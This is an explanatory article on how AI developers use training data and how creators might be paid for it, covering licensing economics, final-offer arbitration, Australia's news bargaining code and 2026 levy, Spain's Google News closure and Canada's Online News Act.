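# Paying the sources of AI training data: bargaining codes and collective licensing

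## Who supplies AI training data and why payment is hard to arrange

Generative AI systems, which produce text, pictures or music on request, learn from works that people made for other purposes, such as newspaper articles, novels, encyclopedia entries, photographs, songs and forum posts. Most of those people have received nothing for this use. The sources range from newspaper groups with their own legal departments to individuals who once answered a question on a forum. Since 2023 AI companies have signed licensing deals with some of the largest sources, while publishers, authors' groups and legislators have proposed schemes to pay the rest. Most of these schemes copy either laws that make online platforms bargain with news publishers or societies that license music for many composers at once.

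### Three points at which developers use a work

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of them in pretraining. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates pretraining with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The model receives "there are few" and predicts the next word. The training software compares the prediction with Austen's word, "people", and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Repeating this step over trillions of words and word fragments (tokens) produces a general model of language.

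The open web supplies most of this material. Developers commonly use Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and Wikipedia, which can be downloaded in full. Some have also used pirate libraries of whole books. Datasets of scraped pages made up 82 per cent of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The mix is weighted because developers often repeat sources they rate highly, such as Wikipedia, more than others.

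In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of selected examples, so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of task. Developers often pay for these examples, unlike pretraining data, because material such as a lawyer's criticism of a model's answer cannot be scraped until someone writes it. Mercor, a start-up, recruits contractors who know software engineering, law or medicine to help OpenAI and other developers improve their models' answers in those fields (Palazzolo, *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*). *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts Mercor's revenue at about $450 million a year.

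Grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, happens after training, when a user asks a question. If a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can write a few search queries, send them to a search engine, read the full text of the top results (articles from CBS and Billboard, in the Copyright Office's example) and answer from them. The model's parameters do not change. The system fetches specific pages to answer each question, and it will need to fetch pages again for the next one.

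This makes grounding the easier use to charge for. A publisher can keep tomorrow's articles from the system by putting them behind a paywall, but it has no similar leverage over a model that has already finished pretraining. The Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, told the Copyright Office that it knew of no technique for removing whole works from a trained model at scale. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, writes in ProMarket that several of the best-known "training" deals are at least partly about something else. He reads OpenAI's agreements with the publishers Axel Springer and News Corp as a fee for reaching paywalled articles and a licence to summarise them for users. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so its deals with Google and OpenAI look more like sales of reliable access.

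### Why a market does not arise by itself

A newspaper may spend months on an investigation, but copying the finished article costs almost nothing, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call something with these properties a public good. They expect too little of it to be produced where anyone may copy freely, because copiers share the benefit while the maker bears the cost. Legislatures created copyright to address this. It gives the maker of a work the exclusive right to copy and distribute it for a limited time. A licence is the owner's permission for someone else to do so, usually for money and on conditions. An exception is a use that the law allows without permission, such as fair use in the United States, where courts have been deciding case by case whether fair use covers AI training. Some exceptions have an opt-out, meaning that they cover a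 work unless its owner has objected. The European Union's rule on text and data mining is an example.

Data is also hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that anyone who examines it can copy it, so sellers of good data struggle to prove its quality without giving it away.

The large number of owners also makes payment hard to arrange. Copyright covers almost anything original that someone writes down, including product reviews and forum posts, and pretraining draws on all of it. For each agreement, a developer has to find the owner, settle terms and keep to them, which takes about the same effort whatever the work is worth. If a blog post is worth a tenth of a cent to the developer and an agreement costs $20 to make, the two sides won't make one, however reasonable they are. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*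 (2026) describes the cost of connecting millions of creators with dozens of AI companies for each act of use as "astronomically high".

Sag goes further, arguing that licensing can never supply enough data for a leading language model. In his view, any single book or post contributes approximately nothing, although the whole collection is valuable. Deals for large catalogues avoid that problem, but the catalogues are too small. He and a co-author calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.

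Publishers dispute the conclusion. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, points to reports of hundreds of deals within two years and argues that the difficulty is mostly with amateur material, which should not decide the terms for journalism and books. She is general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association whose members hold catalogues that are easy to license. Her point and Sag's can both be true. In practice, they differ over how much amateur material a good model needs, and the answer seems to vary by medium. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3 per cent of the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. The Copyright Office thought voluntary licensing workable for popular music and stock photography, but did not think the growing list of deals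 showed that it would work for everything.

Even if agreements cost nothing to make, there would still be few buyers. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) model one AI firm buying from many creators who hold strong rights and can sell without friction. The firm offers less than is needed to elicit the work that would be best for society, because it saves more on price than it loses in quality. The shortfall is largest for creators with the most unusual work, since the firm prefers data that represents typical content. This result is theoretical, and competition among developers should soften the effect, but it shows that clear legal rights alone need not produce good prices.

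Buyers also know more than suppliers about how works are used. A developer knows which datasets it used, how often it repeated each one, and which pages its system fetched last week, but a photographer knows none of this. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, argued against opt-outs because only those who make the copies know what they are copying. In Sag's view, though, even the developer cannot reliably tell which books or articles shaped a given answer, so neither side can measure how much each work contributed.

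### What each side gets if talks fail

Bargaining power depends heavily on each party's outside option, meaning what it gets if no deal is made. For example, a publisher's archive might add $10 million to a developer's profits but cost the publisher $1 million in lost subscriptions. If the developer can't get the archive any other way, any price between $1 million and $10 million leaves both better off than no deal. Splitting the $9 million gain evenly gives a price of $5.5 million.

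Now suppose the developer can copy the archive without asking, with a one-in-twenty chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $10 million. That risk costs the developer $500,000 on average. The publisher loses its subscriptions whether or not it signs, so signing gives up only the chance of damages, which is also worth $500,000 on average. Leaving legal fees aside, the price settles at about $500,000, even though the archive is as useful as it was before.

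Substitutes also lower the price. If the developer cannot copy without permission but already has a rival archive that would bring in $8 million of the $10 million, it will pay at most $2 million for this one, and the even split falls to $1.5 million. If the two publishers withheld their archives together, the developer would lose the full $10 million. That is the economic case for bargaining as a group, and the reason competition authorities watch such groups.

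A law can directly change the outside option, which is what each side gets without a deal. If either side can call in an arbitrator and both expect an award of $4 million, the publisher won't accept less and the developer won't pay more. They will therefore settle for about $4 million, perhaps without going to arbitration. The developer could still avoid paying by giving up the archive, but it wouldn't want to at this price.

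*Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), by Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future, applies this reasoning to the present market. Keller argues that nothing in EU law prevents rightholders from negotiating licences together. He attributes the small number of licences to the low legal risk of training on publicly available material, which gives developers little reason to pay. The existing deals mostly fit his account. Developers have paid for content they could not otherwise access, and some have paid while a lawsuit was pending or likely.

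### Four ways of arranging payment

An individual deal leaves all of this as it is. The other arrangements each change some part of the bargain.

| Arrangement | Who sets the price | Who may refuse | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deal | The two parties | Either party | Whoever controls the catalogue, usually a publisher or platform |
| Forced bargain | The parties, or an arbitrator if talks fail | The source; a platform under the law can escape only by giving up the content | Producers who qualify under the law |
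| Collective licence | A collecting society and the users, sometimes with a court or tribunal behind them | Users, and owners who stay out | Owners, under the society's rules and after its costs |
| Levy | The legislature or a public authority | Nobody who falls under it | Whoever the law names, with or without a copyright claim |

Prices vary widely between individual deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list $5,000 for a HarperCollins book, €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track, two to four cents for a stock image, about $60 million a year from Google to Reddit, and more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp.

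A bargaining code is a law that requires a large platform to negotiate with content producers, usually with arbitration if they cannot agree. It helps producers who would have little to fall back on without a deal, but it does much less about the difficulty of dealing with many sources, since someone still has to negotiate for each of them.

A collecting society gathers the rights of many owners, sells users a single licence covering them all and divides the proceeds. The Copyright Office estimates that this could reduce thousands or even millions of transactions to a manageable few. Under an extended collective licence, the society's terms also cover owners who never joined, unless they opt out. Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use at a set rate and owners cannot refuse. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, finds the statutory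 licence best for society as a whole under most of the assumptions he tries. The Copyright Office sees it as a last resort for markets that cannot work.

A levy requires no licences. The state charges AI companies, typically a share of their revenue, and distributes the money through a fund. Keller favours a levy partly because a fund can pay contributors that a market in copyright licences would leave out, such as Wikipedia, open-access repositories and public broadcasters.

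### Two questions for the evidence

In most individual deals, the money goes to an intermediary, such as a publisher or platform, and doesn't reach the people who made the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals, only seven of which pay the creators. News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users are among those who receive nothing. HarperCollins splits its $5,000 equally with the author, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its AI revenue, a share their unions secured. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) covers 73 deals and finds only six that mention sharing revenue with contributors.

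Peukert argues that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to guarantee income from old ones, so a payment scheme should be judged by the new material it brings about. A lump sum for an archive may be fair, but it gives the archive's writers no reason to write more.

Paying creators for training data can also lead some of them to stop selling their work. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform, much like Shutterstock, that sells creators' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to price the pictures so that even the weaker creator makes some sales, or she will leave and withdraw her data. If she receives a share of the AI revenue, she stays without selling anything, so the platform raises the price of the pictures and her customers switch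 to the AI. She earns more than before, all of it from supplying data. The model takes the quality of her work as given, so it doesn't show whether she would keep making pictures as good as those that trained the AI.

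## How Australia's news bargaining code produced deals

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, the first law of its kind, took effect on 3 March 2021. Within about a year Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, had signed more than 30 agreements to pay Australian news businesses. They signed so that the government would not apply the code to them, and it never did.

### The regulator's finding

In December 2017 the government asked its competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to study how digital platforms affected the media and advertising markets. The ACCC reported in July 2019 that Google and Facebook had become "unavoidable trading partners" for news businesses. Rod Sims, its chair at the time, explained the problem in Bill Grueskin's *Australia pressured Google and Facebook to pay for journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022). Sims said the platforms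 need journalism but not any particular publisher, while every publisher needs both platforms. Guardian Australia got more than half its traffic from them, so withdrawing its articles would have lost it those readers with little effect on the platforms.

The government first hoped for a voluntary code. By April 2020 the ACCC thought platforms and publishers were unlikely to agree on payment, and the pandemic was cutting publishers' advertising income, so the government ordered a compulsory code. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook briefly blocked news there in February 2021. Parliament passed the code into law soon afterwards.

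### From registration to arbitration

The *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (Parliament of Australia, 2021) sets out the procedure. A news business must first register with the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). The company needs revenue above A$150,000 in the latest year or in three of the last five. Its outlets must exist mainly to produce core news, meaning reports on public affairs and on events of local or national significance. They must also serve mainly Australian audiences, follow professional editorial standards and be independent of the people they cover.

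A registered news business can make a platform bargain only after the responsible minister has designated that platform, which means formally naming the company and the services that fall under the code. The minister must consider whether there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the platform and Australian news businesses, and whether the company has already contributed significantly to the news industry through its agreements with publishers. The second requirement was added after the bill reached the Senate, with the last-minute changes that, according to iTnews' *Australia's landmark media code clears parliament*, Facebook secured in return for restoring news.

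Once the minister has designated a platform, any registered business can give notice that it wants to bargain, alone or in a group. Both sides must then negotiate in good faith. If a platform refuses to talk or makes clearly unreasonable offers, the maximum penalty is the greatest of A$10 million, three times what it gained, or, if a court can't work out the gain, 10 per cent of its yearly Australian turnover. If the two sides don't agree within three months, they go to mediation, which can last two months, or four if both sides want an extension. After that, only the publisher can send the question of payment to arbitration.

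The code uses final-offer arbitration. Each side proposes one lump sum to cover two years of news and cannot change it. A panel, normally of three people, must choose one of the two figures. It may adjust the more reasonable one only if both would be highly likely to seriously harm Australian news or consumers.

In choosing, the panel has to weigh:

- the benefit that the platform gets from the publisher's news;
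- the benefit that the publisher gets from appearing on the platform;
- the publisher's reasonable costs of producing the news;
- the platform's reasonable costs of making it available in Australia;
- whether the payment would put an undue burden on the platform's business.

The Act has no formula for combining these, but it requires the panel to bear in mind the imbalance of power between the two sides. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) describes this as a way for the panel to consider what the two sides would have agreed on equal terms. After the platforms objected to an early draft, the government made sure that the benefit to publishers counted. As a result, a publisher that gains a lot from the visitors a platform sends might receive very little, although the panel cannot order it to pay the platform.

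A designated platform may not carry or rank publishers differently because it owes some of them money. To avoid paying, it would therefore have to stop carrying all Australian news rather than drop only the publishers that demand payment. The Act also lets a platform and a publisher sign a private agreement so that the bargaining and arbitration rules do not apply between them.

### Why final-offer arbitration restrains claims

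In ordinary arbitration, the panel can name any figure. If it tends to choose one between the two claims, each side gains by exaggerating. Final-offer arbitration makes exaggeration risky, because the panel may choose the other side's figure.

Suppose a platform offers A$4 million, a publisher asks for A$12 million, and the panel thinks A$7 million would be fair. If the panel picks the offer closer to its estimate, it picks A$4 million, which is A$3 million away, while the publisher's figure is A$5 million away. If the publisher had asked for A$9 million, it would have won that amount. If the platform had instead offered A$1 million against the publisher's A$12 million, its offer would have been further from the estimate and it would have had to pay the A$12 million.

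In practice neither side knows the panel's estimate. Suppose both expect it to fall between A$4 million and A$10 million, with every figure in that range equally likely, and the platform offers A$4 million. The publisher's prospects then depend on what it asks for:

| Publisher asks for | Chance that the panel picks it | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| A$8 million | 2 in 3 | A$6.7 million |
| A$10 million | 1 in 2 | A$7.0 million |
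| A$12 million | 1 in 3 | A$6.7 million |
| A$14 million | 1 in 6 | A$5.7 million |
| A$16 million | None | A$4.0 million |

The publisher does best on average by asking for A$10 million, and by the same arithmetic the platform's best reply is A$4 million. The method therefore deters claims that no panel would find fair, but it doesn't make the two offers meet in the middle. In *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill (1983) showed that under most common assumptions about what the arbitrator might think fair, the best offers stay at least two standard deviations apart. A standard deviation here measures how widely the arbitrator's possible estimates are spread.

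A publisher that fears losing will moderate its claim further. By asking for A$8 million instead of A$10 million, it gives up about A$0.3 million on average but raises its chance of winning from a half to two-thirds. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* showed that the side that dislikes risk more makes the more reasonable offer. Under a news code, that side will often be the publisher, since an award that is trivial to Google may decide whether a small newsroom can pay its staff.

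The same dislike of risk leads most parties to settle. Anyone who would rather not gamble prefers a guaranteed A$7 million to a coin toss between A$4 million and A$10 million, and settling also saves the cost of the panel. Major League Baseball uses final-offer arbitration for salary disputes, and Hanany, Kilgour and Gerchak (2007), in *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, note that more than 80 per cent of the negotiations that could go to arbitration end in agreement first. To estimate the Australian code's compliance costs, officials assumed that 75 per cent of bargaining processes would reach a panel, a figure they called conservative, but none did.

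### Deals under a threat

No arbitration panel ever sat under the code because no minister ever designated a platform. Google and Meta began negotiating before parliament had passed the law. If they signed enough agreements, the minister could conclude that they had made a significant contribution to the Australian news industry and choose not to designate them.

Nobody defined how many agreements were enough. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), the official review of the code's first year, describes this as an advantage because the platforms may have kept signing deals beyond what they thought necessary, to be safe. Publishers without deals told the review that the platforms had used the same vagueness to stop early.

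Meta's conduct supports the publishers' case. It appears to have stopped negotiating in the second half of 2021, and told the review that its budget was limited and that some news businesses would inevitably miss out. It held preliminary talks in February with SBS, a public broadcaster for Australia's multilingual communities, but refused in July to go further. It also turned down The Conversation, a non-profit site where academics write about the news. Meta gave neither of them a reason, and Google paid both. Misha Ketchell, The Conversation's editor, thought Meta had calculated that it had "paid enough people now".

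The signed deals also made the threat of designation harder to carry out. Several publishers told the review that their existing agreements would end if the minister designated the platform. Designating Meta to help SBS could therefore have cost the ABC, the larger public broadcaster, its Meta money. After leaving the ACCC, Sims wrote a report recommending that Meta be designated (Mediaweek, *Rod Sims recommends Meta be designated under Media Code in new report*, 2022). The government had left designation out of the review's terms of reference, and by August 2023 it had still not designated any platform, according to a ministerial briefing in the Australian Treasury's *News Media Bargaining Code Review*.

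### Who received the money

The review counted 23 agreements with Google and 13 with Meta, treating each group that bargained together as one publisher. Country Press Australia, for example, represents about 160 regional newspapers but counts once. The gap between the platforms comes mostly from smaller publishers. Google had signed with eight of the nine major news businesses on the review's list, and Meta with seven. Google had signed with all 14 of the smaller ones, and Meta with five.

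The size of the payments is much less certain. The agreements are strictly confidential, and neither the platforms nor the publishers gave Treasury the terms, although it had stressed that it needed them. Sims estimated from what publishers had told him that the payments exceeded A$200 million in the first year. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) put the reported value at over A$250 million a year and warned that nobody could give an accurate figure. Sims also used A$250 million a year in a later article for the Melbourne Institute, *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism*. He attributed about 70 per cent of that to Google and put the total since the code began at about A$1 billion. No one has checked any of these estimates against the contracts.

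The secrecy affected prices as well as public accountability. Google knew all the offers it had made, but each publisher knew only its own. "There was no market," Ketchell told Poynter (2022), an American journalism institute. Google offered The Conversation enough to pay one or two journalists on a staff of about 30, and Ketchell accepted without knowing whether that was a lot. When he heard that similar newsrooms had done better, he asked for more and got a modest increase.

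Individual payments have come out through leaks and estimates, most of them collected by CJR. The uses below are mainly what publishers told Treasury.

| Publisher | Reported payment | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp Australia | At least A$70 million from the two platforms, within a wider arrangement that includes advertising | Not disclosed |
| Nine Entertainment | More than A$50 million a year from the two platforms | New journalists and products, numbers not disclosed |
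| Guardian Australia | About A$5 million | More than 40 extra journalists, not all because of the deals |
| ABC | Not disclosed | 57 regional posts |
| Solstice Media | Not disclosed | Three journalists, training, software and expansion into Queensland |
| Country Press Australia members | About A$31,000 to A$62,000 a year per newspaper, from Google | Not disclosed |

Large companies took most of the money. If the News Corp figure is annual, News Corp and Nine together received about half of the total or more. If all of Country Press Australia's newspapers were paid within the range in the table, Google paid them between A$5 million and A$10 million a year in total, compared with at least A$30 million for Nine alone.

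The ABC offers the clearest evidence that payments produced journalism. It had promised to spend the net revenue on regional and rural reporting, and by the time of its submission it had staff in 19 locations under the scheme, ten of which previously had no such posts. Guardian Australia made the more cautious claim that the contracts gave managers the confidence to bring forward investments they would otherwise have made later. McPherson Media Group, which publishes regional papers, expected platform money to cover up to 30 per cent of its editorial salaries. That money may have kept existing journalists in work without adding any.

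The hires that publishers have counted account for only a small part of the payments. The ABC, Guardian Australia and Solstice reported about 100 posts between them, which even at A$150,000 each would cost A$15 million a year, out of more than A$200 million. Nine and News Corp received far more than the Guardian and gave no hiring numbers. The code does not require publishers to spend the money on journalism. Treasury rejected proposals to add that requirement, partly because a publisher might do more for its future reporting by paying off debt.

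Treasury reported new jobs but did not count newsrooms that closed or cut staff over the same period, so its review cannot show whether Australia ended up with more journalists. The payments did not remove the need for other help. In 2022 the government offered A$15 million in grants to regional, independent suburban, First Nations and multicultural print publishers, and found 208 applicants eligible.

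### Whether it worked

Treasury called the code a success because it judged the agreements "highly unlikely" to have happened without it. The failed attempt at a voluntary code supports that judgement, as does Nine's statement to the review that it doubted many deals, if any, would otherwise have followed. The case that the code got platforms to pay is therefore strong, but it is more doubtful whether the money went to the right publishers.

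Hal Singer, an American economist, argued that the code gave too much to large media companies. Once those companies had their own deals, he said, small publishers had lost their strongest allies and faced the platforms in a weaker position. Google made a similar complaint to American regulators, though it had an interest in keeping such laws out of the United States. Commercial Radio Australia told Treasury that 90 per cent of commercial radio networks had failed to reach a deal with Google and 95 per cent with Meta. Croakey Health Media, a non-profit site that covers Indigenous health, registered under the code but received no payment from either company.

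Sims replied that companies employing at least 90 per cent of Australia's journalists had signed deals. That figure is consistent with the complaints, because a few large companies employ most journalists. He also argued, in *Across the ditch, news bargaining code makes a difference*, that each policy should serve one objective. The code's objective was to correct unequal bargaining power, and Treasury likewise said that the government could use grants to support media diversity. This is a fair defence of the code, but it implies that bargaining rewards publishers for their value to a platform, which may have little to do with which newsrooms most need the money.

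The other main objection was that the code charged for links. Under the Act, a platform makes news available even if it only links to it, so a link can lead to a claim for payment. The platforms argued that links send publishers readers, that publishers were responsible for earning money from those readers, and that any newsroom could keep its pages out of search results. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the panel to count the benefit of those readers. The payment is also a lump sum, so extra links don't increase it during the two years an award covers. Leaving search was of little use to publishers that depended on the platforms for half their traffic.

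In the private deals, the platforms avoided the issue by paying for something else. Google often paid publishers to supply stories to News Showcase, where editors assemble small groups of their articles, and Meta paid for material in its Facebook News section. This suited large newsrooms better than small ones. Matt Nicholls, who edits the *Cape York Weekly* and writes most of it, told CJR that posting several stories a day was impossible for a paper like his "unless you're putting absolute rubbish on your website". One paper in Victoria filled a Showcase slot with sponsored content about a denture clinic.

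Meta's agreements ran for three years, while Google's with Nine and Seven West Media, another broadcaster, ran for five. In 2024, as its deals were expiring, Meta announced that it would not renew them. According to Sims's figures, this decision put about A$75 million a year at risk.

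## When platforms drop news, and the levy that charges them anyway

When Meta let its Australian deals lapse in 2024, the minister could still have designated it under the 2021 code. But Meta would have had to bargain only while Facebook and Instagram carried Australian news, which it could have removed. The government acknowledged this gap in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) and proposed a charge that platforms would owe whether or not they carry news.

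A law that charges platforms for carrying content cannot raise more than a platform would lose by dropping that content. If news earns a platform $30 million a year and the law would cost it $60 million, the platform does better to drop the news. Publishers then receive nothing and also lose the readers the platform used to send them. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021, and Meta blocked it in Canada in 2023.

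### Google News closes in Spain

In 2014 Spain changed its copyright law to make news aggregators, which list other sites' headlines with short extracts, compensate publishers through a collecting society. Publishers could not waive the payment, even if they wanted Google News to list them for free. Google said its news service carried no advertising and made no money, and closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect. Google's search engine continued to link to Spanish newspapers.

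The closure let economists test both sides of a long-running argument. Publishers argued that Google News took readers from them, because people who read a headline and an extract there often did not click through. Google said the service sent publishers readers who would not otherwise have come. If the publishers were right, visits to their sites should have risen after Google News closed.

Athey, Mobius and Pal, in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), used browsing records to compare people who had relied on Google News with similar people who had not. After the closure, the Google News users read about 20 per cent less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10 per cent. Small publishers bore almost all of that loss. Large ones saw no significant change, because readers knew them and could go to their sites directly. The reading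 that people did not replace was mostly breaking news, hard news and subjects that their favourite papers covered badly.

Calzada and Gil, in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), compared the change in daily visits to Spanish news sites with the change over the same period at sites the closure had not affected. Visits to the Spanish sites fell by 14 per cent relative to the others, and smaller outlets again lost more. They also found signs that advertising revenue had dropped.

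Surprisingly, the second figure is larger, even though it covers all visitors and the first covers only people who had used Google News. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, because a reader who arrives from an aggregator often reads one article and leaves, so losing that reader means losing a whole visit but only one page view. The 14 per cent is probably towards the high end of the true effect, but both studies point the same way, and neither supports the idea that publishers gain readers when an aggregator disappears.

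Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Germany the same year. Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that would not license them for free. Axel Springer held out for about two weeks and then gave in, reporting that its traffic from Google search had fallen by 40 per cent and from Google News by 80 per cent. Calzada and Gil put the fall in total visits to Axel Springer's sites at 8 per cent.

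Google News came back to Spain in June 2022, after a new law had let publishers negotiate their own terms.

### Facebook's week in Australia

Facebook blocked news in Australia on 18 February 2021, while parliament was still debating the code. Australians could not see or share news from anywhere, and people in other countries could not share Australian news. The block also took down the pages of state health departments, fire services, charities and the national weather bureau, a few days before the country's first Covid vaccinations. Facebook said it had blocked these pages by accident. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents from whistleblowers who said the company had deliberately blocked too much in order to pressure the government.

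Facebook argued that it had little to lose by dropping news, while publishers needed the visits it sent them. It said that news made up less than 4 per cent of what Australians saw in their feeds, and that it had sent publishers about 5.1 billion free visits in 2020, which it valued at A$407 million. These are Facebook's own figures, given while it was negotiating. The government agreed to amendments within a week, and Facebook restored the pages.

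With those amendments, Facebook could keep news and still avoid designation. Canada's law offered Meta less room.

### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, copied final-offer arbitration from Australia. Unlike in Australia, no minister had to designate the companies it covered. The Act applied to any search or social media company that made news available and exceeded set thresholds for global revenue and Canadian users. A company could avoid arbitration by persuading the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), that it had already agreed to pay enough. Officials worked out a formula for how much was enough, which they expected to cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

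Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August 2023. It said news links were less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their feeds. Later that month wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife and parts of Kelowna, and Meta refused the government's requests to lift the block. The block suggests that Canadian news was worth less to Meta than C$62 million a year, or that Meta was willing to lose money in Canada to discourage other countries from passing similar laws.

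The best measurements come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. For *Old News, New Reality* (2024) its researchers followed the accounts of Canadian news outlets on several social networks before and after the block, and surveyed Canadians about where they got their news. They found that:

- outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram;
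- they had not made up the loss elsewhere, so their engagement across all the networks fell by 43 per cent;
- about 30 per cent of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting altogether;
- Canadians were seeing roughly 11 million fewer news posts a day on the two services;
- only 22 per cent of Canadians knew that a block was in force.

Local outlets lost the most, because a small-town paper may have had little besides a Facebook page to reach readers, whereas a national newspaper has subscribers who come to its site or app. The findings are limited because the researchers compared the same outlets before and after, with no similar country as a control, and because engagement with a post is only a rough guide to an outlet's income. But a fall of 85 per cent within a year is too large to be explained by a gradual trend. People continued to share news as screenshots,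 so the platforms kept some of the conversation about news without the links that sent readers to publishers.

Meta seems to have lost very little. Reuters reported at the end of August 2023 that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day and the time they spent on it had hardly changed, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Those data cover only the first month, when users would barely have begun to form a habit of going elsewhere, but they are consistent with what Meta had said about the place of news in its feeds.

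Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but it settled in November 2023. It had more to lose than Meta from dropping it, because a search engine is worse without news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to a single body that divides the money among news businesses. In return it avoided bargaining with each publisher and the risk of arbitration. The payment was well below the C$172 million that officials had expected. In 2022 the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses the cost of legislation for MPs, had estimated that the law would bring publishers C$329 million a year from all platforms.

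The regulations limit private broadcasters to 30 per cent of Google's money and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, to 7 per cent. Newspapers and online outlets get the rest, in proportion to the hours their journalists work. The CRTC approved the arrangement in October 2024 and exempted Google for five years. A small outlet now receives a share of Google's payment but cannot reach readers on Facebook and has received nothing from Meta under the Act.

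Both the law and the block remained in place after Mark Carney became prime minister in 2025. That August, he left open the possibility of repealing the Act when reporters asked. In December, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer listed the Act among the Canadian measures he wanted resolved before the United States extended the North American trade agreement.

### Australia's charge on advertising

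Australia had two ways to close the gap. In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, opposition senator Henderson (2026) argued that parliament should have amended the code to treat a platform as publishing news whether or not it did, an idea she credited to Rod Sims. That would have kept arbitration, but the panel would have had to price news that the platform didn't carry and gained nothing from. The code had never applied to Meta, so the company had not broken the law by walking away, although Henderson told the Senate it had.

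The government chose a tax, the News Bargaining Incentive, which Parliament passed on 20 August 2026 and which came into force a week later. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group falls under the law if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million active Australian users a month, or a search engine with more than 10 million, and if its Australian advertising revenue from those services exceeds A$250 million a year. The four companies likely to qualify are Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. Search services that rely mainly on a large language model fall outside the definition.

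A group that passes these tests owes 2.75 per cent of all that advertising revenue, including the first A$250 million. The charge is based on revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 bill depends on 2024–25 revenue. The group owes the charge whether or not it carries news, and can avoid it only by signing deals with publishers or shrinking below the thresholds.

Reports from the day of the vote, including SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026), gave the rate as 2.5 per cent. That was the figure in the bill as the government introduced it on 13 August. According to CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a last-minute government amendment raised it to 2.75. CCIA is an American technology trade group that opposes the law, but KPMG, the law firm JWS and the tax publisher IBFD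 all give the same final rate. The other terms also moved several times during 2026:

| | April draft | 3 August | 13 August | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue charged | All Australian revenue | Digital advertising | Digital advertising | Digital advertising |
| Fewest publishers a platform must pay | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest share of the charge that one publisher's deal can clear | 25% | About 17% | 25% | 25% |
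| Offset for deals with small publishers | 170% | 200% | 200% | 200% |

The offset for deals with large publishers was 150 per cent in all four versions. The law defines small and medium publishers as those with turnover below about A$50 million.

### What a platform would pay

A platform with A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue would owe 2.75 per cent of that, or A$55 million. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, so deals worth A$36.7 million would eliminate the charge. Each dollar it pays a small publisher reduces the charge by A$2, so A$27.5 million would be enough.

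Two rules stop the platform from spending all the money on one news group. It gets no offset unless it has new deals with at least eight separate groups. No single group's deal can offset more than A$13.75 million in this example, a quarter of the charge. Spending more than A$9.2 million in the year on a large publisher's deal, or A$6.9 million on a small publisher's, therefore earns no further offset.

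| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | None | A$55.0m | A$55.0m |
| Splits A$36.7m among eight large publishers | A$36.7m | None | A$36.7m |
| Splits A$27.5m among eight small publishers | A$27.5m | None | A$27.5m |
| Pays three large publishers A$9.2m each and five small ones A$1.4m each | A$34.4m | None | A$34.4m |
| Pays A$36.7m to one large publisher and token sums to seven others | A$36.7m | A$41.3m | A$77.9m |
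| Splits A$36.7m among only seven large publishers | A$36.7m | A$55.0m | A$91.7m |

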